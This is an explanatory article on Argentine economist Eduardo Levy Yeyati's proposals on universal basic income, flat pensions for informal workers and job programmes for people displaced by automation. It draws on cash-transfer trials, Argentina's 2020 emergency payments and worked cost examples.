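# Eduardo Levy Yeyati on universal basic income and income support for workers displaced by automation

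## Background and first proposals, to 2017: a flat pension and a pilot of universal income

Eduardo Levy Yeyati is an Argentine economist who has written since the 2010s on how people will get an income if technology reduces the amount of paid work. He took a first degree in civil engineering in Buenos Aires and a doctorate in economics at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the academic papers listed in his Brookings curriculum vitae, *Eduardo Levy Yeyati*, concern banking, exchange rates and public debt. His work was closer to the present subject in 1991 and 1992, when he ran the statistics department of Argentina's social security agency, which compiled the data on registered employment and wages. He was later chief economist of the central bank in the crisis year of 2002, spent several years at Barclays Capital, and chaired the Buenos Aires think tank CIPPEC from 2014 to 2016. After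 advising the government of President Mauricio Macri, he became founding dean of the School of Government at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in 2017, and since 2024 he has also been a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. His most relevant books here are *Después del trabajo* (2018), on Argentine employment, and *Automatizados* (2024), written with Darío Judzik. He also still writes newspaper columns, including *La profecía que se devora a sí misma* in La Nación (Levy Yeyati, 2026), in which he disagreed with people who promise that computing power will make the future predictable.

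A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no test of income and no duty to work. People rarely keep to that definition in public debate. Francese and Prady, in *¿Qué es el ingreso básico universal?* (2018), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, pointed out that the name covers schemes with little in common, from cash for a group of unemployed people in Finland to a twelve-year payment to adults in Kenya. Academic proposals share only very wide coverage and few or no conditions. Levy Yeyati also uses "universal income" loosely, for a family of schemes.

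According to La Nación's *De qué se trata realmente un ingreso básico universal*, the debate over universal basic income arises from concern about automation in rich countries and about people whom existing social programmes don't reach in developing ones. Levy Yeyati's first proposal, a pension, came out of the concern in developing countries.

### Insurance that depends on a registered job

In a contributory system, social insurance benefits depend on contributions paid while in registered employment. Latin American countries took this model from Bismarck's Germany, and it works well where most people spend most of their lives in registered jobs. But many Latin Americans do informal work, which is paid work not registered with the tax and social security authorities. A builder or cleaner who works informally for cash has no record of contributions from that work and, under the ordinary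 rules, reaches old age without a pension.

*El ingreso ciudadano en debate* (2016), an article in the journal Nueva Sociedad, lists the conditions for other welfare benefits: a disability pension requires a finding of incapacity, an ordinary pension or health insurance requires past premiums, unemployment insurance requires proof of being out of work, and social assistance requires proof of poverty. An informal worker who has some kind of work and is neither disabled nor destitute meets none of these conditions, which is why a payment that requires only citizenship is appealing.

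In *Lineamientos para una reforma previsional*, a CIPPEC working paper, Cohan, Díaz Frers and Levy Yeyati (2010) examined the share of the Argentine workforce paying pension contributions in 2009, by income group, and concluded that unemployment and informality weighed most on the poorest. They argued that if only contributors receive a pension, in proportion to what they paid, the system carries the inequalities of working life into old age and deepens them. It leaves out the people with the least savings, although public pensions were originally meant to make up for missing savings.

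The contributory system also worked poorly for the people it covered. At the end of 2009, Argentina had 8.2 million contributors and 4.8 million pensioners, or 1.7 contributors for each pensioner. Cohan and colleagues calculated that paying an average pension worth 35% of the average wage took a 22% tax on wages, and that reaching 82%, the ratio promised in a 1958 law, would have taken a 51% tax.

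In practice, Argentina had already stopped relying on contributions alone to fund pensions. Workers and employers paid in about 59 billion pesos in 2009, while the state paid out almost 78 billion in pensions. General taxes more than covered the gap. They made up 42% of the social security agency's resources and included a share of value added tax, which informal workers pay on every purchase. In *El “82% móvil”*, a short policy brief of the same month, Cohan and colleagues used this to answer critics who complained of pensions for people who had "never contributed". They argued that everyone contributes by paying taxes.

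Governments had meanwhile filled gaps in pension coverage with *moratorias*, amnesties that let people of pension age buy the years of contributions they lacked and pay for them in instalments deducted from the pension. Cohan and colleagues, using the agency's figures, reported that coverage among people of pension age rose from 57.6% in 2006 to 86.7% in 2010. A longer series in CIPPEC's *En busqueda de equidad y sostenibilidad* (2024), drawn from household surveys, puts coverage at 70 to 80% before the amnesties, so the size of the increase depends on the source. In both sources, coverage ended up close to universal. Other countries in the region also worked around their contributory rules, and a World Bank volume covers such efforts in fourteen countries.

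The objection in the 2010 papers was to the method. Because an amnesty depends on a government choosing to grant one, informal workers cannot know whether there will be another by the time they retire, and the treasury cannot plan for the cost. These problems existed before automation displaced any workers, but automation that pushed people out of registered jobs would make them worse, since those people would lose their contribution record along with their wages.

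### The universal old-age allowance

Cohan, Díaz Frers and Levy Yeyati therefore proposed to make the coverage permanent through a universal old-age allowance, a public pension that did not depend on past contributions. In September 2010 they called it the *Asignación Universal de la Tercera Edad*. CIPPEC's *Seguridad social*, a memo for the winner of the 2011 presidential election, proposed it again under a slightly different name. Levy Yeyati signed the memo, with Cohan and Díaz Frers as collaborators. They modelled the pension on Argentina's recent universal child allowance, which paid families outside registered employment. They noted that the child allowance had cost several times less than the pension amnesty and had reached the poor more directly.

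In the working paper, the allowance goes to women over 60 and men over 65 who lack the required contributions. The memo's wording is broader and covers anyone at or past pension age who is no longer economically active. A person who kept working would therefore not qualify, which counts against reading the scheme as a basic income for the old.

The authors proposed basing the allowance on need, unlike a contributory pension, which is based on the wage it replaces. As an example, they suggested an amount equal to one basket of basic goods for an older person, which they put at roughly 82% of the basket for an adult. They wanted the allowance to rise with the price of that basket.

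Contributions would still count above the floor. Someone with a full record would get at least the minimum pension, as before, and former higher earners would keep a pension based on their average pay over the last ten years, up to a ceiling. For people with a partial record the authors wrote a formula:

pension = A + (n/N) × (M − A)

Here A is the allowance, M the minimum pension, n the years a person contributed and N the years that a full record requires. With an illustrative allowance of 60, a minimum pension of 100 and a full record of 30 years, someone who never contributed gets 60, someone with 15 years gets 80, and someone with all 30 gets 100. Every registered year raises the pension, whereas under the old rules a person who fell one year short could get nothing unless there was an amnesty.

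In the memo, Levy Yeyati proposed paying for pensions from the general budget. Pension contributions would go into the treasury's revenue, and the social security agency would only administer benefits. He treated pensions as part of the safety net, and workers' contributions as closer to a tax than to savings. The state's pension reserve would shrink on paper, since about 60% of it was the government's own debt, and the rest would become a fund for recession years.

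The authors knew the standard objection: if everyone gets a pension anyway, why would anyone contribute, other than from fear of the law? Levy Yeyati replied in the memo that the existing system had already destroyed most of the incentive to contribute. Low-paid workers reasonably expected an amnesty to rescue them, and registered workers had watched inflation and repeated crises erode the pensions they had paid for. He argued that workers would be more likely to register for a smaller pension that the state could deliver than for a larger one it could not. This is plausible, and the formula for partial records does reward contributing, but the papers include no estimate of how many workers would register or stop registering. The incentive is also weakest where informality is highest, because someone who expects to work only a few registered years gains little from each of them.

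Wider coverage would cost money, so the authors paired it with a gradual rise in the pension age. They estimated that each extra year would postpone retirement for some 300,000 people and save 4.2 billion pesos. Since employers might not want all these older workers, they added a wage subsidy, under which the state would exempt employers from payroll contributions for men over 65 and women over 60. They argued that this would cost the treasury nothing, because it was already collecting hardly any contributions from people of that age. The declared aim was to subsidise work rather than retirement, which is in some tension with an unconditional payment.

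Levy Yeyati expected resistance to the plan, and in the memo he ranked its parts by political difficulty, with the higher pension age as the hardest. The allowance would also meet resistance, first because it would be lower than the minimum pension granted under the amnesty. Of two people with the same thin record, the one who retired later would get less. Levy Yeyati defended this on grounds of fairness and solvency, but conceded that somebody would have to tell the public that the amnesty had been too generous. Much of the opposition had also just used its political capital on the "82% móvil", a bill to raise the minimum pension to 82% of the minimum wage, which Congress passed in 2010 and the president vetoed. That campaign treated a pension as a replacement for a wage, an idea Levy Yeyati wanted to abandon. And because payment and indexation would be automatic, no government could take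 credit for an increase.

In a 2026 interview with El Cronista, a Buenos Aires business newspaper, Levy Yeyati described the 2011 plan as a New Zealand-style system. New Zealand pays residents past a certain age a flat, tax-funded pension, whatever they earned or contributed. He said that the text had circulated in Congress, that most people are "fanatics" of the contributory system, and that many would protest if everyone were paid the same. But the CIPPEC memo does not mention New Zealand, and its plan would not have paid everyone the same, because contributory pensions were added to the flat one. The plan would mostly have taken from people hoping for the next amnesty, whereas a true New Zealand pension would have taken something from people with long contribution records.

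### The column of February 2017

By 2016 officials were using similar language. Emilio Basavilbaso, then head of the social security agency, was working on a "citizen's income" for pensioners and children, according to *Basic Income in Argentine News*, a collection of reports by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that studies and promotes basic income. Levy Yeyati addressed the people between those ages. On 1 February 2017, while presiding over a council on production at the Ministry of Production, he published a column in La Nación whose title translates as "A universal income that compensates for poverty and unemployment". The description below relies on BIEN's English account of the column, not the Spanish text.

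Levy Yeyati began the column with the long history of the idea, from Thomas More to Martin Luther King and on to politicians of the day such as Jeremy Corbyn in Britain and Benoît Hamon in France. Levy Yeyati wrote that universal income had supporters and opponents but still no agreed design, and set out three possibilities. The first was the unconditional payment that the most committed advocates want. The second was the negative income tax, which Levy Yeyati called the conservative version and associated with the American economist Milton Friedman. It guarantees an income through the tax system, paying only people whose income falls below a set level and reducing the payment by a fixed share of each unit they earn. Francese and Prady note that Friedman meant it to replace all American social assistance. The third was a compromise between the other two, an income floor for people who already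 earn something, which is in effect a wage subsidy.

The differences are easier to see in an example with three people who earn 0, 50 and 100 a month. These numbers are illustrative and are not Levy Yeyati's.

| Earnings | Universal payment of 30 | Negative income tax (guarantee of 30, withdrawal of 50%) | Floor of 60 for earners only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| 100 | 130 | 100 | 100 |

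The universal payment adds 30 to every income, before the taxes that fund it. Under the negative income tax, the person without earnings gets the full 30, and the payment falls by half of any earnings. The person who earns 50 therefore gets 5, for a total of 55, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of 60. The floor raises the income of 50 to 60 and does nothing for the other two people.

Paying the three of them takes 90 under the first scheme, 35 under the second and 10 under the third. But the first two have the same net cost if the government funds part of the universal payment with a 50% tax on the first 60 that anyone earns. The middle earner then pays 25 and the top earner 30, which leaves the three with 30, 55 and 100, as under the negative income tax. Other taxes have to cover 35 in both cases. The two schemes differ mostly in who handles the money and when. The government sends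 the universal payment to everyone and partly recovers it through taxes, while under the negative income tax it pays only the difference.

The difference is larger in a country with much informal work. If the middle earner is unregistered, the tax office records no earnings and pays the full 30, so this person has 80, as much as under the universal payment. A registered colleague on the same wage has 55. The negative income tax then penalises registration, which Latin American treasuries particularly want to avoid. A floor that covers only registered jobs rewards registration instead, because the unregistered worker stays at 50 and the registered one gets 60.

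The floor gives people a strong reason to take a first job, since any wage is topped up to 60, but no reason to move from a wage of 50 to one of 60, because they end up with 60 either way. An employer could even cut the wage to 40 and leave the state to make up the difference. The floor also gives nothing to someone who loses a job to a machine and doesn't find another, even though most discussion of automation is about such workers.

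Levy Yeyati then raised two moral questions that any design has to answer. Should the state pay only people with a registered job, as a supplement and a reward for effort, or everyone, including those who have no intention of working? And should people with lower incomes receive more, should everyone receive the same, or should those who work most receive the most? A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. The negative income tax also reaches people who do not work, but gives more to the poor. The floor is paid only to people who work. None of the three, as described here, gives most to those who work most; the state would have to pay a percentage on top of each wage to do that. BIEN remarked that Levy Yeyati used the term more broadly than many speakers elsewhere and did not commit to any of the options. The column is therefore better evidence of his interest in the subject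 than of support for a universal basic income in the strict sense.

Levy Yeyati thought Argentine politics would need several years to be ready for the full discussion, but that the country could already design and run a pilot like the one Finland had started in 2017. He expected poverty and unemployment to dominate the development agenda in the coming years, and argued that a pilot would not cost much and would give the debate information it lacked.

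The Finnish trial was a slightly odd model for answering the questions in the column. The trial, whose results came later, paid a selected group of unemployed people for a short time. A copy of it could show whether unemployed Argentines look for work less, or take more registered jobs, when they receive the payment whether or not they work. It could not show how people who already have jobs respond to a payment or to the taxes that fund it, and it could not settle the moral questions. BIEN's account of the Argentine proposal also gives no amount, duration or number of recipients.

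Levy Yeyati sounded more sceptical in a June 2017 article on robots and work in the technology magazine Infotechnology, which El Cronista also published. Levy Yeyati said universal basic income was an old idea that nobody had ever put into practice: "It is like communism, there are no true cases." Argentina had something similar because it covered certain minimums, Levy Yeyati said, but people still held to a Protestant ethic in which whoever does not work is lazy.

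The comparison with communism holds for whole countries but is less exact for smaller places. The article itself described a trial in Otjivero, a village in Namibia, where every resident under 60 received about 13 dollars a month in 2008 and 2009. The journalist had also spoken to Rubén Lo Vuolo, president of the Argentine citizen's income network, who did not want the payment treated as a patch for jobs lost to machines. Lo Vuolo asked whether existing as a human being should be enough to entitle someone to a basic income, and thought the answer meant rethinking how society is organised. Levy Yeyati kept to his more limited request from February for small pilots to find out how such a policy would work in Argentine society. He did not expect to see it in the country for another 20 or 30 years.

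## 2018 to 2019: the book "Después del trabajo" and the evidence from trials

About a year after asking for a universal income pilot, Levy Yeyati published *Después del trabajo* ("After work"), a 352-page book on what automation would do to Argentine jobs. One of its ten chapters is about universal income. The book also has long discussions of training, social insurance, and the workers whom social insurance doesn't cover.

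Levy Yeyati expected technology, on average, to reduce employment and wages in the end. Jorge Remes Lenicov, a former economy minister, quoted the relevant passage in Universidad Nacional de San Martín's *Boletín de la Economía Mundial* (2019). Optimists, Levy Yeyati wrote, think that machines raise workers' productivity and therefore their pay, and that the extra spending creates demand for more output. Sceptics think the machine takes over the task, so the worker accepts a lower wage or loses the job. Technology may also create occupations that nobody can yet name. But Levy Yeyati leaned towards the sceptics because artificial intelligence was moving into tasks that had seemed impossible to automate.

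### Social protection and the labour contract

Carlos Colabello, who teaches economic history at the Universidad Nacional de Cuyo in Mendoza, concentrated on education and social protection in his review of the book, also titled *Después del trabajo. El empleo argentino en la cuarta revolución industrial* (Colabello, 2019). Levy Yeyati complained that social protection depends too heavily on the labour contract. Registered employees have full cover. Many self-employed people pay into the *monotributo*, a simplified tax scheme with modest social security, which companies and public offices also use to keep regular staff without giving them an employee's rights. Other self-employed people pay high taxes and pension contributions and get little back. Unregistered workers have no formal benefits at all. Levy Yeyati had made the same complaint about pensions in 2010, and in the book he extended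 it to working life.

He compared three ways in which rich countries had made their labour markets more flexible. The United States deregulated without adding social protection. Union membership, already low, fell further, and wages became more unequal.

In Germany, union members, mostly in competitive industries with high value added, kept coordinated wage bargaining and generous job protection. The country allowed looser rules for workers in services and less productive industries. Many of them ended up in "mini-jobs" with poorer social protection, of which the state pays a larger share.

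In the Scandinavian countries, collective agreements cover safety, holidays, leave and training, while wages are negotiated within each company. Unions, employers and the state jointly finance and manage a training fund open to all employees. Collective bargaining also covers service workers of all skill levels, and wages differ less between sectors than in Germany. Levy Yeyati suggested that this model would suit Argentina best.

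Its advantage is that people whose jobs disappear can get training even if they didn't work in a protected industry. But the fund is for employees, and in 2019 Levy Yeyati told a conference of the business association IDEA that more than half of Argentine workers were informal or independent, El Cronista reported. A fund run by unions and employers has no obvious way of reaching a street vendor or an unregistered builder, so Argentina would have to register far more workers first or pay for the others from general taxes.

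Colabello went further than the book on this point. He cited its figure that employees made up 75% of the labour force in the leading economies in 1975, and asked whether social security should cover every kind of work, and even people who do not work, if that share fell. He thought that with such coverage, flexible jobs and social protection would no longer be competing aims. This comes close to an argument for a universal payment, but it is the reviewer's argument, not Levy Yeyati's.

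To help workers move to new jobs, Levy Yeyati recommended short courses split between classroom and company, which people would probably repeat several times in a working life. He thought, however, that retraining a worker of 40, for example, was possible but rather unlikely to succeed. According to Wakeman (2018), he said when presenting the book in May 2018 that the workforce of the next 25 years consists of people who already have jobs and households, so better schools would come too late for them. If he was right about both retraining and schools, many displaced workers will need an income for longer than a short course lasts.

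The book still ends hopefully. Levy Yeyati thought that market discipline, businesses' need to sell what they produce, and a state that redistributes wealth would most likely balance growth and distribution. Colabello found it curious that workers have no part in this search for a solution. The objection is fair, because the Scandinavian model relies on organised workers, who negotiate the agreements and help run the training fund. Unions appear in Levy Yeyati's description of that model, but in the ending Colabello describes, only businesses and the state act.

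### What chapter seven asks

At the presentation, Levy Yeyati said that people fear the end of the eight-hour day because they associate losing work with losing income, but that losing one need not mean losing the other. In Wakeman's account, he then spoke of new sources of income that would be competitive on the world market and did not mention a public payment.

He took up public payments in chapter seven, "Ingreso Universal". Colabello, who gives the chapter one sentence, says Levy Yeyati asks how a universal income might affect how much people choose to work, while also considering the fiscal side. Colabello does not report an answer. Remes Lenicov argued for a universal basic income in the bulletin that quoted the book, but the argument was his own.

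The two questions in the chapter are linked, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people earn 100 each and the state pays everyone 30. The payments cost 3,000 and total wages are 10,000, so a flat tax of 30% on wages covers them. If people then work 10% less, wages fall to 9,000 and the tax has to rise to 33.3%. A higher tax makes work less rewarding, so people may cut their hours again. The state could still fund the scheme after a small fall in labour supply, but it might not be able to after a large one.

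Theory does not settle how large the fall would be. Extra money lets people work less. But an unemployed person who loses a benefit on taking a job gains little from the wage, and a payment that continues after they start work removes that penalty. A trial in Finland mostly tested the effect of removing the penalty, and a later one in the United States mostly tested the effect of extra money.

### The Finnish and American cash trials

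Finland's government paid 560 euros a month, tax-free, to 2,000 unemployed people for 24 months from January 2017. It chose them at random from about 175,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, according to the Argentine outlet Canal Abierto. The sum was roughly what the basic unemployment benefit paid after tax, so people who stayed out of work were hardly richer than before. Unlike people on that benefit, participants kept the money if they found a job and did not have to prove that they were looking for one.

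The first results, published in February 2019, showed that recipients were neither better nor worse than other unemployed people at finding work, though they had less stress, fewer health problems and more confidence in the future. The final results followed in May 2020. Wallin reported in *Dos años de renta básica universal demuestran mejoría en cantidad de empleo* that recipients worked six days more than the comparison group in the second year. Sur's *Renta básica*, a commentary in a Colombian magazine, adds that this gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

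The gap was still small, and its cause is uncertain. In 2018 the government began cutting the benefits of unemployed people who did too little work or training, which put more pressure on the comparison group than on the recipients. According to the commentary in Sur, the gap would have been wider without this reform. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because the reform came into force during the trial.

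OpenResearch, a US non-profit, ran its trial from 2020 to 2023, funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published the employment results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). In the trial, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received 1,000 dollars a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received 50 dollars a month. Although the title uses the term "guaranteed income", the payment did not shrink as people earned more.

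The recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour force participation was two percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the transfer, the recipients' income was about 1,500 dollars a year lower, or one eighth of the 12,000 dollars they received. Vivalt and colleagues found that the largest part of the freed time went to leisure, and found no improvement in job quality.

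The Finnish and American results are compatible. The Finns mainly gained a better reason to take a job and worked slightly more, whereas the Americans mainly gained money and worked slightly less. A universal basic income on top of existing wages would resemble the American trial for most people, and the Finnish one for people who now live on a benefit they would lose by working.

Neither trial shows what a permanent, nationwide payment would do. Someone who knows the money will stop in two or three years has good reason to keep a job. A permanent payment is worth far more over a lifetime and could lead people to cut their hours further, or take a long course that a temporary payment would not cover.

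The participants also paid no new tax to fund the payments, and the Finnish trial left out people who already had jobs. The American trial included them but left out higher earners, who would pay more in tax than they received.

A trial with a few thousand recipients is too small to change a country's wages or prices. If everyone received the money, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs, or might be able to pay less. El Cronista's *Los sorprendentes resultados del experimento de Sam Altman*, a commentary on the American trial, lists the effects on inflation, immigration and the tax system among the open questions. The results are even harder to apply to Argentina because many people there work informally. Unregistered workers can often keep a benefit while earning, so they already avoid the penalty for working that the Finnish payment removed.

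### Trials of programmes that help people into work

Levy Yeyati's own research on trials dealt with active labour market policies, which are programmes that help people into work. He circulated a review with Martín Montané and Luca Sartorio in 2019, and a version with Alfonso Gauna as an additional author appeared in the journal Economía (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025). That version, *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?*, is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of results from many studies. It draws 668 estimates of effects on employment or earnings from 73 studies of 102 programmes. All the studies assigned people at random to a programme or a comparison group.

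Most of these estimates compare everyone who was offered a place, including those who did not take it up, with everyone who was not offered one. This keeps the comparison fair but understates the benefit to those who took part. The table gives the median gain over the comparison group and the median cost per participant in 2010 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Type of programme | Programmes | Earnings | Employment | Cost |
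|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies and public works | 10 | 16.7% | about 11% | 1,500 to 1,750 |
| Support for the self-employed | 24 | 16.5% | 11% | 1,500 to 1,750 |
| Vocational training | 46 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 1,500 to 1,750 |
| Job-search help | 22 | close to 0 | 2.6% | 277 |

About a third of the estimates, 214 of 668, were positive and statistically significant at the 5% level. 23 were significantly negative, and 431 were not significantly different from zero. If none of the programmes had any effect, chance would produce about 17 significant positive results, so at least some evidently work. But most of the estimates do not show a clear gain, and the median of 16.7% is not a forecast of what a new wage subsidy would achieve.

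Wage subsidies also had the best results when the authors adjusted for differences in participants, countries and economic conditions. Estimates for wage subsidies were 58 percentage points more likely to be positive and statistically significant than those for job-search help. For training and for support to the self-employed, the difference from job-search help was 20 points. The margin of error on the 58-point figure runs from 32 to 84 because the group contains only seven wage subsidies and three public works programmes, in which the state hires people directly. Those are different policies, and earlier reviews found that public employment had negligible effects. The trials assigned people to programmes at random, but countries did not choose subsidies, or whom to serve with them, at random, so the ranking of programme types is less reliable than the result of any single trial.

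Levy Yeyati and colleagues warned against concluding that "wage subsidies work". They compared this to saying that swallowing chemical compounds works, when some are poison and others are aspirin. A subsidy's effect depends on its design, the people and the place.

Information on costs is also limited. Only 51 of the 102 programmes reported spending per participant, and only 22 included a thorough cost-benefit comparison. There are only five cost figures for wage subsidies and public works, and a finance ministry could not use them to work out whether a subsidy costs less than the extra earnings it produces. Comparing participants with non-participants also does not normally show whether an employer hired a subsidised worker in place of someone else, in which case total employment did not rise.

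The people in the trials also differed from the workers most at risk from automation. Their average age was about 28, and only 20 of the programmes took place in Latin America and the Caribbean. Results for people over 24 were 19 percentage points less likely to be positive and significant than results for all ages together. This fits Levy Yeyati's doubts about retraining 40-year-old workers, so the medians probably overstate how much the same programmes would help a 50-year-old machine operator.

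Unemployment matters too, because a wave of automation could leave many people looking for work at once. When the authors left out job-search help, they found that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the chance of a positive and significant result by about two percentage points, or two to three for training alone. This makes sense, because training can hardly raise employment if the jobs do not exist. But with all programmes included, the link was too weak to separate from chance, and in one calculation of the size of the effects it ran slightly the other way. An earlier review by Card and colleagues (2017), which also included studies without random assignment, found that such programmes did better in recessions. The evidence therefore does not settle whether a government can rely on these programmes in a slump.

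Among vocational programmes, those that gave trainees money were 18 percentage points more likely to show a clear gain. The authors suggested that the money made up for the earnings people lost by studying instead of working, or encouraged them to attend. Calculations based on the size of the gains gave weaker support for the benefit of paying trainees. Even so, cash and training may work better together than either alone, and a displaced worker with a family to support can rarely take a course without some income.

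### McKenzie's doubts, and Levy Yeyati's own position

David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, was more sceptical. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), he argued that many of these programmes do much less than governments assume, partly because city labour markets in developing countries already work reasonably well. Levy Yeyati and colleagues write that he found modest effects at most on jobs and earnings in most cases, though subsidies might help create temporary employment.

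The two reviews differ less in their findings than in their tone. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used McKenzie's review as one of their sources of studies, so the evidence overlaps, and their count of 431 estimates without a significant effect is consistent with his conclusion. McKenzie covered only developing countries, while about a third of the programmes in the later review were in rich ones, so his caution is the better starting point for Argentina. A temporary subsidised job could support someone through a recession, but it would not replace an occupation that has disappeared.

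In the meta-analysis, Levy Yeyati reports that wage subsidies did well, without recommending that governments adopt them. He came closer to a policy position at the IDEA conference in 2019. According to El Cronista, he emphasized vocational training and said that subsidies and exemptions could help as long as they did not go to disappearing jobs. He did not say which subsidies he meant. In an article for Americas Quarterly, he likewise called for training aimed at growing services such as care, education and tourism.

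He also gave the conference a reason to doubt that cheaper labour would be enough. He asked the business people present how many would hire a *piquetero*, a member of Argentina's protest movements of the unemployed, if they could pay a lower wage. Only a few raised their hands. "It is not only a question of prices," he told them. The same doubt applies to wage subsidies for employers, which work by lowering the price of hiring. His one definite proposal of this kind was still the exemption from payroll contributions for workers past pension age, which he had made in 2010. The income floor for people with earnings, which BIEN reported from his 2017 column, was only one of the options he had listed there.

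## 2020: emergency payments and the cost of a universal income

In 2017 Levy Yeyati had expected Argentina to wait another 20 or 30 years for a basic income. Less than three years later the government was sending cash to almost nine million people. On 20 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home because of the coronavirus, and street vendors, cleaners and builders lost the daily earnings they lived on. Social insurance could do little for them. Only 9.3% of unemployed people received unemployment insurance, according to the Argentine government's *Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia* (2020), partly because claimants needed at least a year in a registered job.

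### Emergency payments in Argentina and Brazil

The *Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia* (IFE), or emergency family income, paid 10,000 pesos, about 150 dollars at the time. Informal workers, domestic workers, unemployed people and the lowest earners in the *monotributo* could apply if aged 18 to 65. Only one member of each family could receive it, and people with a pension or unemployment benefit did not qualify. The IFE was far from a universal basic income, but it did not require past contributions or work in return.

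The government made three payments between April and September, to an average of 8.8 million people, at a total cost of about 265 billion pesos, according to the Argentine government's *Medidas de Emergencia Frente a la Pandemia* (2021). The recipients were roughly one in five inhabitants. Barousse, Cafarelli and Olivieri (2020), in *Impacto financiero del COVID-19*, a report by the budget office of the Argentine Congress, counted 258 billion pesos spent by early October, about 1% of GDP by their figures. The social security agency gave a lower share, 0.77%, in El Cronista's *Bono IFE ANSES*, presumably because it assumed a larger GDP.

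Reaching people was difficult because about half of the intended recipients had no bank account and many did not appear in the state's records. Claudio Lozano, an economist and director of the state-owned Banco Nación, later calculated that the IFE had reached about 80% of people in informal work, El Cronista reported.

Brazil's emergency aid was much larger. About 68 million people received at least one payment, and the total came to 293 billion reais, according to the federal audit court's *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (TCU, 2022). The cost in 2020 was about 4% of GDP. The court estimated that 54 billion reais, or 18%, went to people who did not qualify or who wrongly received an extra share as single mothers. It blamed incomplete databases and reliance on applicants' own statements about income and family, which officials could rarely check for informal workers. The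 estimate is rough because the court compared recipients with a household survey from 2019, before the pandemic.

A universal payment would avoid most of these errors, since officials would only have to verify each person's identity. But recipients made up about a third of Brazil's population, so paying everyone the same amount would have cost around three times as much. That increase is far larger than the 18% lost to errors.

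### The panel of May 2020

On 21 May 2020 Levy Yeyati discussed universal basic income on an online panel with Laura Carvalho of the University of São Paulo and Marcela Eslava of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. The Americas Society and Council of the Americas (AS/COA) hosted the panel and summarised it in *Universal Basic Income*. Levy Yeyati said that the political and moral debate about a truly universal payment had yet to take place. Such a payment would also go to the wealthy, and the alternative was to spend the money on vulnerable groups. He recalled that universal basic income had earlier come up in discussions of automation, as a supplement for people who would work fewer hours for lower pay.

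Levy Yeyati argued that the emergency had made the question of a universal income urgent but had not settled it. In a lockdown, people can agree to support a street vendor whom the state has forbidden to work, whatever they think of paying someone who chooses not to work. Anyone proposing a permanent payment has to answer the questions he had asked in 2017.

He was more definite about existing programmes. In an interview with the magazine Apertura in late May, he predicted that the IFE would be politically hard to remove. He wanted to combine it with the other cash programmes in a "universal income floor", without leaving anyone out or accidentally paying anyone twice. He did not specify whether everyone would receive the same amount or only people below the floor would receive a supplement, and the cost depends heavily on that choice. He also said the state needed more registered workers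 and more firms paying taxes.

The prediction was wrong, because the government ended the IFE after the third payment. Daniel Arroyo, the minister of social development, supported a basic income, but the economy ministry obstructed it. In *Oportunidades, espejismos y bloqueos de la renta básica universal*, Filgueira and Lo Vuolo argued that older obstacles also made Latin America a poor setting for a basic income: fragmented social protection, unions that defended their own members, and a consensus in favour of targeted, conditional payments.

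### What a universal payment would cost

The gross cost follows from a short formula:

cost as a share of GDP = (payment ÷ GDP per head) × share of people covered

The formula works for any country because population cancels out. A payment of 10% of GDP per head costs 10% of GDP if everyone receives it and 6.5% if 65% of people do. Claudio Loser, a former head of the International Monetary Fund's Western Hemisphere department, used the same reasoning in Inter-American Dialogue's *Should Countries Provide a Universal Basic Income?*. He calculated that giving the poorest tenth of Latin Americans 10% of average income would cost 1% of GDP, while giving everyone 15% would cost 15%.

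Each IFE recipient got up to 30,000 pesos over the year, about 5% of Argentina's GDP per head. Since 19% of the population received it, the total comes to roughly 1% of GDP, which matches the budget office's figures. If the government had paid every resident 10,000 pesos a month for the whole year, the cost would have been about 20% of GDP.

That is almost as much as the average country in the region collects in all taxes. Americas Quarterly's *Four Steps to Making Guaranteed Income a Reality in Latin America* put average tax revenue at 22.8% of GDP in 2018. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Latin America and the Caribbean 2026* gives the latest figure, 21.7% for 2024. These figures come from different editions of the data, so they do not show a fall. In the current series, the average rose by 1.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. A universal payment of 10% of GDP per head would take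 46% of average revenue at the 2024 level, and paying the same amount to 65% of people would take 30%.

Tax revenue varies widely across the region. Brazil collects 33.7% of GDP, about as much as the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Guyana collects 9.2%. Personal income tax, the obvious way to recover a universal payment from the rich, provides less than a tenth of the region's revenue, or about 2% of GDP. To fund a payment costing 10% of GDP from this tax alone, an average country would have to collect almost six times as much personal income tax as it does now.

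A government could also fund part of the payment by closing existing programmes, but the economist Nora Lustig warned Inter-American Dialogue that this would leave the poor worse off. Suppose a programme gives $10 each to the poorest ten people in a town of 100. If the same money is divided among everyone, each resident gets $1, and the poorest ten each lose $9. A universal payment large enough to avoid this needs new taxes, which may discourage work and meet resistance from the middle class.

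### Withdrawing the payment as earnings rise

The other way to save money is to pay less to people who earn more. In an invented example, five people earn 0, 20, 40, 100 and 340, an average of 100, and the state guarantees each of them 10. The table shows what happens when the state withdraws the payment at different rates.

| Withdrawal per unit earned | Payments to the five people | Cost as a share of total earnings | Gain from taking a job that pays 20 | Gain from hiding that job |
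|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 10, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 4.8% | 18 | 2 |
| 25% | 10, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 3% | 15 | 5 |
| 50% | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2% | 10 | 10 |

A withdrawal rate of 50% cuts the cost by four fifths. But a person who takes the job paying 20 loses the whole payment and ends up only 10 better off. Working off the books would bring in another 10, and income tax and social security contributions would increase the gain from hiding the job. A low rate preserves the incentive to work and declare income, but extends the payment to people with higher incomes.

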